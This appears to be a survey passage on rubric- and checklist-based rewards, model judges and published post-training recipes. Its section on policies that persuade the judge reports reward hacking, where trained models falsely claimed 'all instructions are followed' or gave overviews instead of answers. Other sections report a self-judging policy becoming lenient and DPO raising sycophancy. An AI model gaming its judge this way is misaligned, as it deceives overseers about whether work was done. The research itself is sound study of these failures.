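Following exact constraints is evidently a different skill from general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put most of their effort into coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

Differences in instruction-following scores may reflect models' priorities as much as their skill. Yoon and colleagues compared frontier models on prompts with and without constraints. All the models answered well without constraints, but when constraints were added, the models that met the most of them also lost the most quality. A middling IFBench score may therefore come from a model that favours answer quality over meeting constraints, and only a separate measure of quality can show whether it does.

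## Checklists, rubrics and model judges as rewards

Code can count the words in an email, but judging whether the email is warm or helpful requires reading it. Developers can reward length, warmth and helpfulness together by splitting a request into separate criteria. A program or a model judge checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward score.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to education and defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can verify one at a time. A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions.

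### From a prompt to a reward

If Dana counts as a new client, a rubric for the cleaning company's email might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Dana how to get a quote | 1.0 | Model judge |
| Gives no price | 1.0 | Program, then model judge |
| Is under 120 words | 0.7 | Program |
| Is warm | 0.7 | Model judge |
| Puts no pressure on Dana | 0.3 | Model judge |

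The weights follow Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who give 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. Training then goes like this:

1. Write the criteria for every prompt before training starts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt.
3. Have a program or judge decide whether each response meets each criterion.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.
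5. Train on the scores, either directly with GRPO or by turning high- and low-scoring responses into preference pairs for DPO.

The most common score is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A good reply to Dana that is 125 words long scores 3.0 out of 3.7, or 0.81.

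Judging every criterion separately takes a lot of compute. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and use rubrics with 7.5 criteria on average, so each prompt needs about 120 verdicts. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This takes one call per response and gave better results overall than adding up separate verdicts, but makes it harder to see why a response got its score.

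### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,645 conversations in which the person who wrote each request also wrote its rubric, so the criteria reflect what that person wanted. The rubrics average six to ten criteria, depending on the category. Writing rubrics by hand is too slow for a large training set, so He and colleagues collected a few thousand more from experts and trained a model to write the rest. Its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training.

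A model can also extract criteria from a reference answer. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with only about 150 for safety. The rubric lists the 150 figure as essential, so a response that calculates the total correctly but recommends the full dose loses marks. But the rubric will reward a wrong dose if the reference answer contains one.

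Gunjal and colleagues compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and testing it on 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
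| Model-written rubric, from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked as well as rubrics written by physicians. Rubrics written without the reference answer were only 0.3 points better than showing the judge that answer, so Gunjal and colleagues are too generous in calling this a significant improvement. Much of the gain comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

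Sampled responses are a third source. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduces reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Four Qwen models of different sizes answer each prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter model then lists the ways such answers can fail and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. Using these checklists instead of ones written from the instruction alone raised the trained policy's strict IFEval score from 69.5% to 72.6%, and raised the share of responses that met every constraint on FollowBench, another instruction-following benchmark, from 72.8% to 75.3%. InFoBench scores were about equal.

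*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues that criteria drawn from sampled responses can miss any requirement that all the samples meet or all of them break. If every sampled email to Dana quotes the hourly rate, a model looking for differences between the emails may not write a criterion about prices. The paper's system, ReVeR, therefore writes its criteria from the instruction alone, after reasoning about what the user wants. On 123 instruction-following prompts, its rubrics matched expert ones with an F1 score of 46.3%. Two systems that learnt to write rubrics by contrasting better and worse responses scored 34.9% and 32.2%.

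The experts in that test also worked from the instruction alone, which favours ReVeR. The RLCF comparison used simple prompting rather than a trained rubric writer, so the two results don't really conflict. The rubric writer's ability may matter more than the information it is given.

*Soft-SVeRL* measures this by training Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts whose constraints code could check, but giving it only a model judge's verdicts. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 steps of GRPO with judges of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The starting score was 73.9%.

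| Source of the criteria | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Replacing the judge with an error-free program gave a score of 87.2%. With the smaller judge, better criteria raised the score by up to 11 points, while the judge's remaining errors lowered it by little more than one point.

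### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a rubric has five criteria and the judge is right about each one 90% of the time, independently. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a response gets a reward only if the judge passes it on every criterion. A response that meets all five criteria then gets the reward only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A response that fails one criterion gets it 7% of the time, because the judge has to be wrong about that criterion and right about the other four.

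Averaging the verdicts instead gives the perfect response 0.90 on average and the flawed one 0.74. If the judge scores both responses once, the two rules rank them as follows:

| Result | All or nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response scores higher | 55% | 66% |
| Tie | 42% | 26% |
| Flawed response scores higher | 3% | 8% |

Averaging distinguishes the two responses more often, but it also ranks them in the wrong order more often. It still provides a training signal when no response is perfect, which matters for weak policies and long rubrics.

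Its main drawback is that a response can miss the most important criterion and still meet all the others. Unlike the good 125-word reply to Dana, "Thank you for getting in touch, Dana!" is useless because it doesn't tell her how to get a quote, yet it meets every other criterion.

| Rule | Good reply, 125 words | "Thank you for getting in touch, Dana!" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
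| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average, but zero if an essential criterion fails | 0.81 | 0 |

Only the last rule separates them clearly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for questions about images. Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained on a check of the final answer. The method also makes several other changes, so the gain can't be credited to this rule.

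ReVeR ranks responses more strictly, first by how many mandatory rules they meet and then, only to break ties, by graded qualities such as vividness. A dull email that meets one more rule than a vivid one therefore always ranks higher. This suits explicit constraints, but a generator that wrongly classes a minor preference as mandatory can badly distort the ranking.

The all-or-nothing rule has done better in experiments than one would expect from its sparse rewards. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning with each rule and tested it on AdvancedIF. It scored 58.1% with all-or-nothing rewards and 53.6% with averaged rewards. They report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two, but its scores on the three parts of the benchmark average only 52.8%. AdvancedIF counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours a policy trained on the same rule. Even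 so, averaged rewards did 8 points better on the part that tests instructions from earlier in a conversation.

*Rubrics to Tokens* compares all-or-nothing rewards with averaged rewards on three smaller models. On IFEval, training with all-or-nothing rewards scored 1.3 points lower on Qwen3-4B, 1.1 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points higher on Llama 3.2 3B. Training with averaged rewards became unstable on the Llama model and left it worse than before. Crediting the tokens relevant to each criterion raised the Llama model's all-or-nothing score from 76.2% to 79.5% and took 8.5% more computing time.

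Weights seem to matter less than the email example suggests. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. The judge in their best method gives one score for the whole rubric, and it may already account for which criteria matter.

### Checklists against reward models

RLCF trains offline, despite its name. Before training, the developers sampled pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prompts in a collection of 130,000 real user requests. The model that wrote the checklists also scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and the developers averaged 25 scores per item. For items that code could check exactly, they averaged the judge's score with the program's result. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on these with DPO.

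Training on pairs chosen by a reward model had made the policy better on InFoBench but worse on IFEval. With checklists, the strict IFEval score stayed at 72.6% and the InFoBench score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. The table compares checklists with the earlier alternatives on three other benchmarks, using length-adjusted win rates for AlpacaEval.

| What chose the better response | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
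|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 71.4% | 51.3 | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 55.1 | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4% | 50.8 | 38.1% |
| Judge, overall score | 70.3% | 51.0 | 33.4% |
| Judge and code, with checklist | 75.3% | 54.6 | 37.1% |

Checklists gave the best result on constraints, and training on them didn't lower any scores. But Skywork was better for general chat, by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval. The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models therefore holds for following instructions but not for everything a chatbot does.

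The same judge gave much better training data with a checklist than without one, so the judge's size can't explain the improvement. The program and the judge also complemented each other, as either one alone gave about 74% on FollowBench. However, averaging their scores is odd when a program can check the requirement by itself. If an email is over the length limit, the program gives it 0, but it still gets 45 if the judge gives it 90.

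The checklists were worse than the reward models at predicting which response people prefer on the original RewardBench, but training with them produced a policy that followed instructions better. Scoring the data took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 GPUs, though using five scores per item instead of 25 kept most of the benefit and took less than half the time.

Gunjal and colleagues trained online, so the judge had to score new responses throughout. On the full HealthBench, their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on the judge's overall score. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so the policy may partly have learnt to produce what that model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a better test because it required a model judge only to read answers in an unexpected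 format. The rubric method's relative advantage there was 7%.

### Policies that persuade the judge

In early experiments by He and colleagues, the policy got rewards without following the instructions. It added phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to mark the instructions as followed.

In response, He and colleagues trained the judge, also a Llama 4 Maverick model, on human verdicts. Its agreement with people on new examples, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's o3-mini. They also added two criteria to every rubric, that the response be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations and that it be complete.

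With both changes, the policy's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. He et al. say that the extra criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples instead of counts. The benchmark's judge was o3-mini, whose verdicts differ from people's about as often as the trained judge's do. If the two make the same mistakes, the true gain is smaller. On IFEval, where code checks the responses, the score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, though there was little room for improvement.

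RLCF had a similar problem even though it used offline training. Some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, and the developers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

Liu and Wang counted how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four rubric-based rewards. They used each reward offline, with DPO on the best and worst of eight sampled responses, and online, with GRPO. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM compare two responses by reading them. ReVeR's judge scores one response at a time and can run short Python programs. The table shows strict IFEval scores.

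| Reward | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Rubric-RM (8B) | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Rubric-ARM (8B) | 73.9% | 63.4% |
| ReVeR (4B) | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further (4B) | 76.7% | 76.0% |

Rubric-ARM's reward improved the policy offline but made it much worse online. After online training, 56 of the policy's 541 IFEval responses claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The same policy gained 9 points on Arena-Hard, so the run would have looked successful on that score alone, but the gain fell to 2.5 points after adjusting for style.

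In the DPO run, the policy could learn only from responses the starting model had written, and hardly any of those claimed compliance. During online training, the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the judge and kept doing so.

The policies trained with ReVeR produced claims of compliance at most twice. Such claims don't change the total from a program that counts words. In one example, the prompt required at least 15 uses of the letter "p", and one response had 16 while another had 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters and picked the response with 16 in all six attempts, while Rubric-ARM picked the one with 13 every time.

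Running code doesn't make the judge reliable in general. The better version of ReVeR scored only 55.0% on the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. To assess warmth or tone, its judge still has to read the response, and flattery might sway it as easily as any other judge.

Yu and colleagues try to prevent a related mistake by withholding the correct value from the judge when a criterion has a known answer. A language model copies the relevant value out of the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. A model given the correct value might report it even when the response didn't contain it. Their audits found that this method wrongly passed fewer failed responses.

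### Judges no stronger than the policy

*Soft-SVeRL* also measures how often judges are wrong. Its 20-billion-parameter judge passed 87% of the constraints that a response had met, but also 28% of those it had broken. If these errors were independent, then on a prompt with five constraints the judge would pass all five 51% of the time for a response that met them all, and 16% of the time for a response that broke one.

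The judge did worse when asked for one verdict on the whole response, approving 48% of the responses that met every constraint and 34% of those that didn't. It rejected the other 52% of compliant responses, but some of those rejections may be reasonable, since a judge that sees the whole request can reject a response for poor content that the constraints don't cover. After 500 steps of training, checklists gave an IFEval score of 84.2% and whole-response verdicts 80.8%. With the 120-billion-parameter judge, whole-response verdicts scored slightly higher than checklists, at 85.6% against 85.0%. Checklists therefore seem to help most when the judge is weak.

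Checklists and rubrics don't help enough if the judge is only as good as the policy. When a frozen copy of the starting model judged the responses, training had no effect, and the score went from 73.9% to 73.8%. When the policy judged its own responses, so that the judge changed during training, the score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge, and leniency was easier to learn.

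Continuing to train on labelled verdicts and penalising the approval of failed responses prevented this collapse. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, well below the result of a longer run with a stronger, separate judge.

Other experiments suggest that a judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy if it has some other advantage. In experiments by He and colleagues, the judge and policy started from the same model, but the judge had learnt from human verdicts. ReVeR's 4-billion-parameter judge improved a 7-billion-parameter policy, but it had learnt from the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could run code. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained a policy of the same size much better with a rubric than without one. The rubric contained knowledge from stronger models and reference answers.

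In each case, the extra information came from outside the policy. None of these results shows how to judge work beyond the abilities of the best available models and the people who label their answers.

### Missing criteria

A rubric can't penalise a fault that none of its criteria cover. The email to Dana could promise a free first clean, which the owner never offered, and still score full marks. It would be useful to measure the share of important requirements that a rubric leaves out, but for most open-ended requests nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

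Researchers usually check a rubric's coverage by comparing it with one written by experts. ReVeR's rubrics covered 47% of the experts' criteria for instruction-following prompts and 31% for chat. These figures are only a rough guide to how complete the rubrics are, because some of the missing criteria may be unimportant and the experts may have missed some criteria too.

Training a rubric writer can also make its rubrics less complete. Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further by rewarding it when its rubric ranked a preferred response above a rejected one. Its average accuracy across preference benchmarks rose by 1 point, but its coverage of the experts' instruction-following criteria fell from 47% to 39%. The rubrics lost explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained general ones, such as accuracy. If both responses in a pair are in Spanish, a criterion about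 Spanish doesn't help to rank them, so the training didn't reward including it. A policy trained online with these rubrics could later start answering in English without losing reward.

Adding fixed criteria to every rubric covers some predictable gaps, such as answers that ignore the question. But they can't replace criteria written for each prompt, which Gunjal and colleagues found did better than a fixed list of general criteria. The best safeguard is probably to test the trained policy on something its rubrics didn't cover. An independent check by code revealed the problem with the Rubric-ARM policy.

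### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

If a dataset already contains good answers, a developer can do without both the rubric and the judge. The policy first writes its reasoning $z$, and the program then calculates how probable the reference answer $a^*$ is after that reasoning:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward. Scoring this way takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write its own answer.

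*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several likelihood-based rewards on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Taking the logarithm of the answer's probability was essential for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 50%. The probability of the whole answer is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 51% makes the answer about 50 times more likely, but its probability is still practically zero. The log-probability rises by about 4, which is large enough to learn from.

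On mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability rewards did at least as well as rewards based on checking the final answer. On long answers, including proofs, they only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing during training, so the method had largely turned into fine-tuning. Measures to keep the reasoning long made the results worse.

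Likelihood also depends on the exact wording of the reference answer, whereas a response that makes the same points in different words can still earn full marks under a rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, fine-tuning on expert answers scored 20.4%, and turning reference answers into rubrics scored 35.9%. The tasks and models differ from those in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' work, but extracting criteria looks like the better use of a good reference for long answers.

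## How published training recipes combine the methods

Developers usually train a chat model with several of these methods in turn. Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can measure what that stage changed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does this regularly, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Ai2's checkpoints. Since Tülu 3, Ai2 has used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then at least one more stage. Tülu 2's training ended with DPO.

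### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and train them in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts with responses.
2. DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one.
3. PPO on about 30,000 prompts whose responses a program can check.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct response gets a reward of 10, and any other response gets 0. Half the prompts are maths problems with known answers, and the other half add constraints from IFEval's list to ordinary requests.

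For the preference pairs, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Most responses came from other models, but in some pairs one response came from the fine-tuned Tülu model itself. Including these pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses. Lambert and colleagues call these pairs on-policy, although the other response in each pair came from a different model.

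They also made pairs specifically for instruction following. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one of its constraints, and a response to the looser prompt became the rejected response to the original. For the email to Dana, the rejected response could be a good reply written to a looser limit of 200 words. These pairs raised the IFEval score, but similar sets for maths and code did not improve those skills.

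The table shows scores after each stage for the smallest and largest models. The averages cover more benchmarks than the rows above them, and the set of benchmarks averaged differs between the two sizes.

| Skill (benchmark) | 8B: fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | 405B: fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
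| Exact instructions (IFEval, loose) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement, especially in chat. RLVR mainly improved the skills it rewarded. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it left the average unchanged at 76.2, probably because the policy hardly changed (its KL divergence stayed well below 1). RLVR helped more at 405 billion parameters, where it more than reversed a drop in MATH that DPO had caused.

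RLVR did not harm chat here, but it did when Pyatkin and colleagues later trained on constraints alone from the same 8-billion-parameter DPO checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues stopped training much sooner. Some of their runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other evaluations, so the team chose earlier checkpoints.

### What got worse, and what only seemed to get better

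Safety fell at both stages for the smaller model. The largest drop was on Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests, where the score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. But the score on XSTest, which also penalises refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 90.4 to 93.3. The model seems to have become less likely to refuse in general, which is a mixed result.

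Lambert and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks they had not looked at during development. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on these rose from 29.9 after fine-tuning to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR, so the recipe wasn't just fitted to the development tests. The maths result is less encouraging, because DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points but the score on the unseen maths benchmark by only 0.7. The developers suspect a formatting problem, since MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learnt to use it even where it was unhelpful.

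The score on the unseen coding benchmark fell from 11.5 to 7.4, but the benchmark has only 148 problems, so the difference is about six. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark rose from 12.2 to 21.6.

### PPO in place of DPO

Lambert and colleagues tried replacing the DPO stage with PPO, using the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it used about 14 times as much machine time, running for about 28 hours on two machines compared with 4 hours on one for DPO.

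The comparison gives DPO an advantage, because the developers had tuned DPO throughout the project and trained the reward model only once. Tuning mattered a lot in an earlier experiment, which started from a model with an average score of 55.7. The developers tried six settings of a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, to counter the bias towards long answers, and got scores from 46.8 to 57.3. Two PPO settings gave 54.5 and 55.5, and plain DPO gave 55.2.

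They also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward in the last stage. This made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K scores. Pyatkin and colleagues later had more success with a reward model, but they used it to protect chat quality, which GSM8K doesn't measure.

### Olmo 3 with and without its DPO stage

Olmo 3 is Ai2's 2025 family of models, built from its own base models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three versions: Instruct for conversation, Think for explicit reasoning, and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Instruct and Think follow the same order of training stages as Tülu 3, but use GRPO instead of PPO.

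According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data contain 125,000 Qwen3 pairs that follow Geng and colleagues' size rule and another 125,000 pairs that a GPT judge selected. The reinforcement learning stage for Think rewards maths, code and instruction following.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 tested whether the rejected responses were necessary. Fine-tuning the Think model further on the chosen responses alone lowered its score on every benchmark, while DPO on the full pairs improved it.

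A second experiment tested the effect of removing the DPO stage. The developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 steps of RLVR, starting from either the fine-tuned checkpoint or the DPO checkpoint. They filtered the prompts separately for each starting point, so neither run used problems chosen for the other model. The run that started from the DPO checkpoint consistently did better, and its average across ten benchmarks rose from 72.9 before RLVR to 74.1 after it. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the model without DPO nearly caught up.

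Two other experiments support this. In *Tülu 3*, RLVR on grade-school maths reached the same training reward from a fine-tuned checkpoint as from a DPO checkpoint. However, the policy had to move further from its starting point when it began from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and weaker starting models usually did worse on test problems. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, models trained with GRPO scored higher on IFEval if they had gone through a DPO stage first.

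An offline stage before online training therefore still seems to help. However, all three experiments come from Ai2 and use related recipes, and none gave the run without DPO extra online training to make up for the missing stage. The pairs also contained knowledge from other models, because a much larger model wrote the chosen responses for Olmo 3 and GPT-4o judged the pairs for Tülu 3. DPO might help much less if the policy wrote and labelled the pairs itself.

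The DPO stage also increased sycophancy, which these benchmarks did not measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on the size-rule pairs raised the rate more than training only on the pairs from the GPT judge. This fits the concern that size-rule pairs also teach the larger model's unwanted habits.

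*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that factuality improved across Olmo 3 Instruct's training stages. After DPO, the model made more claims that were supported by evidence, but also refused more often. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. These gains didn't require preference training, however. The base model, when fine-tuned on answers adjusted to its existing knowledge, had a higher share of supported claims than any of the three Olmo checkpoints.

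### Specialists and distillation in 2026

Some of the largest open models of 2026 have a different structure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models, each by supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO with prompts and rewards for its own domain. DeepSeek then combines more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of the specialists, its teachers. It minimises

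$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th teacher and $w_i$ its weight. Here the KL terms pull the policy towards models that have already learnt the skills, instead of holding it near its starting point. The student gets a target for every token it writes, whereas GRPO would give it one score for the whole response.

This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used in its previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek says it made the change because mixed training tends to lose some of the specialists' performance, as does averaging their parameters. A simpler form of distillation compares probabilities only for the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position.

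For tasks that are easy to check, the specialists' rewards come from rules or test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward model with written rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, training it by reinforcement learning both to judge and to write. In *Soft-SVeRL*, judging itself made the policy too lenient unless it also kept learning from labelled verdicts. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with a small but diverse set of human annotations, which may also prevent this leniency.

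*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. It attributes essentially all of its gains to larger and more varied sets of checkable tasks and practice environments for agents. This is good evidence that better data can improve a model without a change of algorithm. It is weaker evidence for DeepSeek's broader conclusion that work on data now yields larger gains than work on new algorithms, because DeepSeek did not test any new algorithms in this release.

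Moonshot AI has taken a similar approach. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with rubrics that the model used to judge its own answers. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and distilled them into a single model. Diogenes's study notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, place supervised fine-tuning before the training of the nine teachers.

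Alibaba's Qwen3 also ends with online training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists its training stages as fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that fuses different modes of answering, and general reinforcement learning. The same source says DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. The data for the second round of fine-tuning came from rejection sampling from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning, much as Llama 2 and Llama 3 reused their own best answers. Outsiders can't measure what each stage did for Qwen3, because Alibaba has not released the data mixture or the checkpoints after fine-tuning.

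### Preference training first or last

Ai2 trains on preferences before checkable tasks, but others do the reverse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) begins reinforcement learning with all the checkable environments mixed together, because this helps keep the model from getting worse at any of them. Software engineering follows as a separate stage, since those responses take much longer to generate. RLHF comes last and is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. Apertus 1.5, another open model, was also trained on preferences after reinforcement learning, using DPO, according to *Represented but misread*.

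In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with maths and chat, putting preference training last was the riskier order. However, they used two narrow datasets, and a large mixed stage like NVIDIA's may be less fragile.

If every task has a reliable check, a developer can train without preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the software company JetBrains that goes straight from fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. Its developers say that a learned reward model would only have added noise.

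| Model | Stages in order | Responses in preference pairs | Reward for checkable tasks | Training signal for open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Fine-tuning, DPO, PPO | Mostly other models', some its own | Answer matching and constraint checks | Pairs rated by GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | Large and small Qwen3 models, plus pairs from a GPT judge | Checks for maths, code and instructions | The same preference pairs |
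| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then software engineering, then RLHF | No DPO in these stages | Checks in many environments | RLHF |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | Fine-tuning, GRPO | None | Programs | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Fine-tuning and GRPO for each specialist, then distillation | None | Rules and test cases | Rubrics, with the policy as judge |

The recipes have more in common than their stage names suggest. Where the full sequence is known, they all start with supervised fine-tuning, except for RL-Zero, and use online training for checkable tasks. They differ in how they train models on other tasks. DeepSeek-V4's specialists have no DPO stage, but this doesn't show that offline preference training has become useless, because no one has published a test of whether adding one would improve them.

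### Compute for each stage

Few developers report how much compute each stage uses. The table gives GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time in hours. The last column comes from *Glasseek* (2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B to search for information.

| Stage | Tülu 3, 8B | Tülu 3, 70B | Search agent, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 192 | 3,200 | 240 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 | – |
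| Reinforcement learning | 520 | 2,880 | 1,536 |

For the smaller Tülu model, reinforcement learning took 6.5 times as much compute as DPO and raised the average score by 0.4 points, compared with 4.1 for DPO. The comparison slightly understates the resources DPO needed, because it leaves out generating the responses and paying for GPT-4o to judge them. Reinforcement learning on the 405-billion-parameter model took about 11,800 GPU-hours. For each model, the developers kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run, so they could have used less compute.

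Agents need far more compute per response. The search agent's run produced 12,800 responses in 100 steps, using about seven minutes of GPU time per response. In the largest case, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where an agent can run code, during training and evaluation.

### Closed models

Much less is known about how closed models are trained. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the model's post-training data. Lambert and colleagues also could not rule out that closed models had been trained on the benchmarks used to compare them with Tülu 3.

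Outsiders don't know which stages the leading closed models go through, whether any are trained with DPO, who or what labels their data, or how much compute each stage takes. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Without the recipes for those two models, outsiders can't tell how much of their lead comes from post-training and how much from the base models.
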